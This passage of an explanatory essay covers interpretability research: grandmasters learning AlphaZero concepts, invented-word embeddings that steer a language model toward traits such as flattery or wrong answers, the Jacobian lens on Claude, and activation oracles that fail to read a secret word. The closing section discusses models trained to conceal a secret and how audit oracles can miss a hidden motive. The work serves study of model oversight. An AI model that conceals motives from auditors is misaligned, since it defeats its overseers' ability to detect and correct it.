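A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to people, because players may know an idea that rarely comes up in their games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that one part of their main example, using a bishop to provoke a pawn move, is familiar to human players.

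### Four grandmasters

The surviving concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues taught them by example. They recruited four grandmasters, each of whom has won a world championship of some kind, according to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves in the same puzzles, along with the main lines of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

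| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

One grandmaster went from solving none out of four puzzles to solving two out of four on a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In the first of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where an enemy pawn could chase it away, and only then moved it to the sensible one. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around the enemy king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. In one continuation, the weakness makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which would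 normally be a terrible exchange.

Another concept was about gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. The grandmaster had considered the right pawn advance but rejected it because the opponent's rook could try to defend the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed there. Schut and colleagues suspect that such mistakes come from principles people learn as beginners, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero was never taught.

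All four players improved, but the fourth did so by a single puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The final puzzles may also have been easier than the first ones. Most importantly, Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, though they did make that comparison for the student network. The grandmasters might therefore have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, rather than any particular concept.

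The study is still reasonable evidence that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. It provides almost no evidence about concepts that no person could grasp, because the teaching test had already removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. If AlphaZero has such concepts, they were probably among the 97.6% that were removed.

### Knowing more than we can tell

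The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier used cycling as an example. A cyclist who begins to lean steers into a curve to stay upright, and at twice the speed the curve must be a quarter as sharp for the same lean. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and explaining it to beginners does not teach them to ride. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and thought people passed it on mainly by example, as when an apprentice watches a master.

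Schut and colleagues taught in much the same way, but the grandmasters could put some of what they learned into words. After seeing the bishop manoeuvre, one grandmaster explained clearly why it was strong, including how White could later use the advanced pawn as a target. The general idea was harder to express. Schut and colleagues describe it as combining better piece placement and restriction of the opponent with tactical opportunities, but this description fits many good chess moves. They also calculated how the concept relates to familiar ones, such as space and recapturing, which adds detail to the description but still gives no instructions for finding the move.

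The experiment shows that the grandmasters could learn without a verbal description. A description might also have worked, but nobody tested this by teaching another group from a well-written page. The standard chess tactics "fork" and "pin" once had no names either, and a good coach might eventually find a name and a short explanation for AlphaZero's idea. The examples alone would fit many different rules, but the grandmasters could rule out most of them from years of experience.

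In some of the final puzzles, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues think the players may have learned the idea but fallen back on more familiar strategies. This is nearly the reverse of what Polanyi described, since the players could state the right move but did not play it.

### Adding one word to a frozen model

A word can also carry a concept from people to a machine. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or fragment in its vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one new embedding and train only that, leaving every other number in the model unchanged. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google:

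1. They give the new word the embedding of an unrelated existing word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
2. They take 700 questions and have a stronger model write three answers to each with some property, such as being only one sentence long.
3. They add "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap.
4. They adjust the new embedding so that Gemma becomes more likely to produce these answers and less likely to produce its usual ones.

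They then tested the word on 100 new questions and calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers it closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, new words closed an average of 92% of the gap. The word for long answers was the exception, at 36%.

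Since the rest of the model has not changed, Hewitt and colleagues can prompt it to explain the new word. They either request synonyms or pose 12 questions about the word and have another model condense the answers into a description. For the word that stands for wrong answers, Gemma produced the description "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The training data for the word contained only questions and answers, with no description of the concept.

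Such a definition might be an invention. To check, Hewitt and colleagues replace the new word in the prompt with its definition and see whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. These are some of the results, as percentages of the gap closed:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
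| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100% means the property was stronger than in the training answers. The long descriptions mostly worked, but this is a fairly easy test because English already has words for all these concepts.

Plug-in evaluation compares the effects of a definition with those of the word, so a definition can pass without capturing what the word has come to mean in the model. For example, the description of the word for wrong answers includes instructions for Gemma to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a score for wrongness does not distinguish them from fluently stated falsehoods. The questionnaire can also mislead, because the model that condenses Gemma's replies may describe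 how they are written and ignore Gemma's explanation. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

### Asking for a "lack answer"

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among others. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer about how to make tiramisu listed the main ingredients and ended with "Repeat". The same request cut the median answer length of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never received the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

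Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to a concept but has a similar effect on a model. Other examples are weaker. When asked for an "unrivaled" answer, Gemma produced a quarter as much flattery as the training answers contained.

Some of these synonyms probably come from the existing words used to initialize the invented ones. The words for flattery and for wrong answers both started with the embedding of "single". Synonyms for the first included "unique" and "unmatched", and synonyms for the second were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", so Gemma may have been partly defining "single". This would not explain "lack", because the word for one-sentence answers started as "accurate". Odd requests also don't always shorten answers, since asking for "a record answer" had no effect.

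It is less certain that machines in general share "lack" as a synonym. Hewitt and colleagues report its effect only on Google's models, which may have had similar training. A person could also guess that a "lack" answer should leave things out. Still, the example shows that a model can respond to an English word in a way a reader would not predict. This may be one way a verbaliser's description can mislead readers and still produce a good reconstruction.

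Most of these experiments do not test whether models have concepts we cannot name, because the researchers chose human concepts and taught them to Gemma. A partial exception is a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. We can describe this property in a phrase, but few people could recognise it in a text. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word in the prompt, compared with 28% with five examples. For short answers, the examples worked better, with 92% success compared with 74% for the new word. An invented word was thus most useful for the concept furthest from ordinary language. But only Gemma learned to use it, and reading the word does not help a person recognise a probable answer.

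### Which states a model can report

Verbalisers and invented words both assume that a model's internal states can be put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked which states a model can report. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts breathing, which the brain usually controls without our noticing, with a plan to go shopping, which we can describe. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues revised their paper partly in response to the two neuroscientists'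 questions.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would affect the words it produces, immediately or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so they averaged it over 1,000 passages. Apart from a rescaling step, this gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

word scores = W × J × h

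Here h is the activation, J is the average effect of a change at that layer on the final layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for words. The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. "J-space" is everything that can be made by combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The lens can also pick up words that the model is not about to write. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", "nine" scored highly in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

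By construction, changing these directions should affect what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the rest of the activation could do the same. They asked the model to tell them about various concepts and recorded its activation just before each answer. They then subtracted the average for other concepts and split the remainder into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in only 5%, although they had scaled both changes to the same size. When they prevented the outside part from altering the J-space in later layers, even this small effect disappeared.

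Explained variance can be a misleading reason for optimism about explaining a model's concepts. An explanation could account for 93% of the variance in a concept's representation and still leave out nearly everything that lets the model report the concept.

The result does not mean that 93% of what a model represents is inexpressible. The outside part may include spelling, grammar and associated facts, all of which people can describe. Nor can the lens count concepts without names, because each of its directions belongs to a single entry in the vocabulary. A concept that takes a phrase to express, or that has no name at all, could at best appear as a few approximate words. (Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions of the method for longer phrases.)

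Another experiment comes closer to Polanyi's idea. The model was given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, it output "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model processed the same passage. The model used the grammatical property correctly both times, but the name was available to it only when the question called for it. People who speak grammatically without thinking about grammar do something similar, though in the model a researcher can measure when the name becomes available.

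### Oracles that miss a familiar word

A reader of activations can also miss a concept that has an ordinary name. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, to play the game of hinting at a secret word without saying it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained a separate activation oracle on the activations of each version. We might expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become an expert at finding "leaf", but it usually got worse at it. These are the average results for models that had trained only on the game and were willing to give hints:

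| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

When the models had learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

The problem depended on which word each oracle had trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva made another model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

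The oracle apparently still represented the concept in its activations but did not turn it into an answer. A linear probe near the end of the oracle identified the concept much more often than the 20% expected by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, the right word became more probable again.

Bersia and Gaintseva do not establish why training had this effect. The oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B, so they did not inherit a habit of concealment from the models with secrets. More likely, traces of "leaf" were present throughout the "leaf" oracle's training but rarely helped it answer a training question, so it may have learned to ignore them.

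The experiment covers one model, five words and an artificial game, but the same thing could happen in a real audit. An investigator might reasonably train an oracle on the model under suspicion, and a motive that influenced everything the model did would be present throughout that training. If the oracle then reported no such motive, the investigator should ask again with an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, from before it could have acquired the motive.
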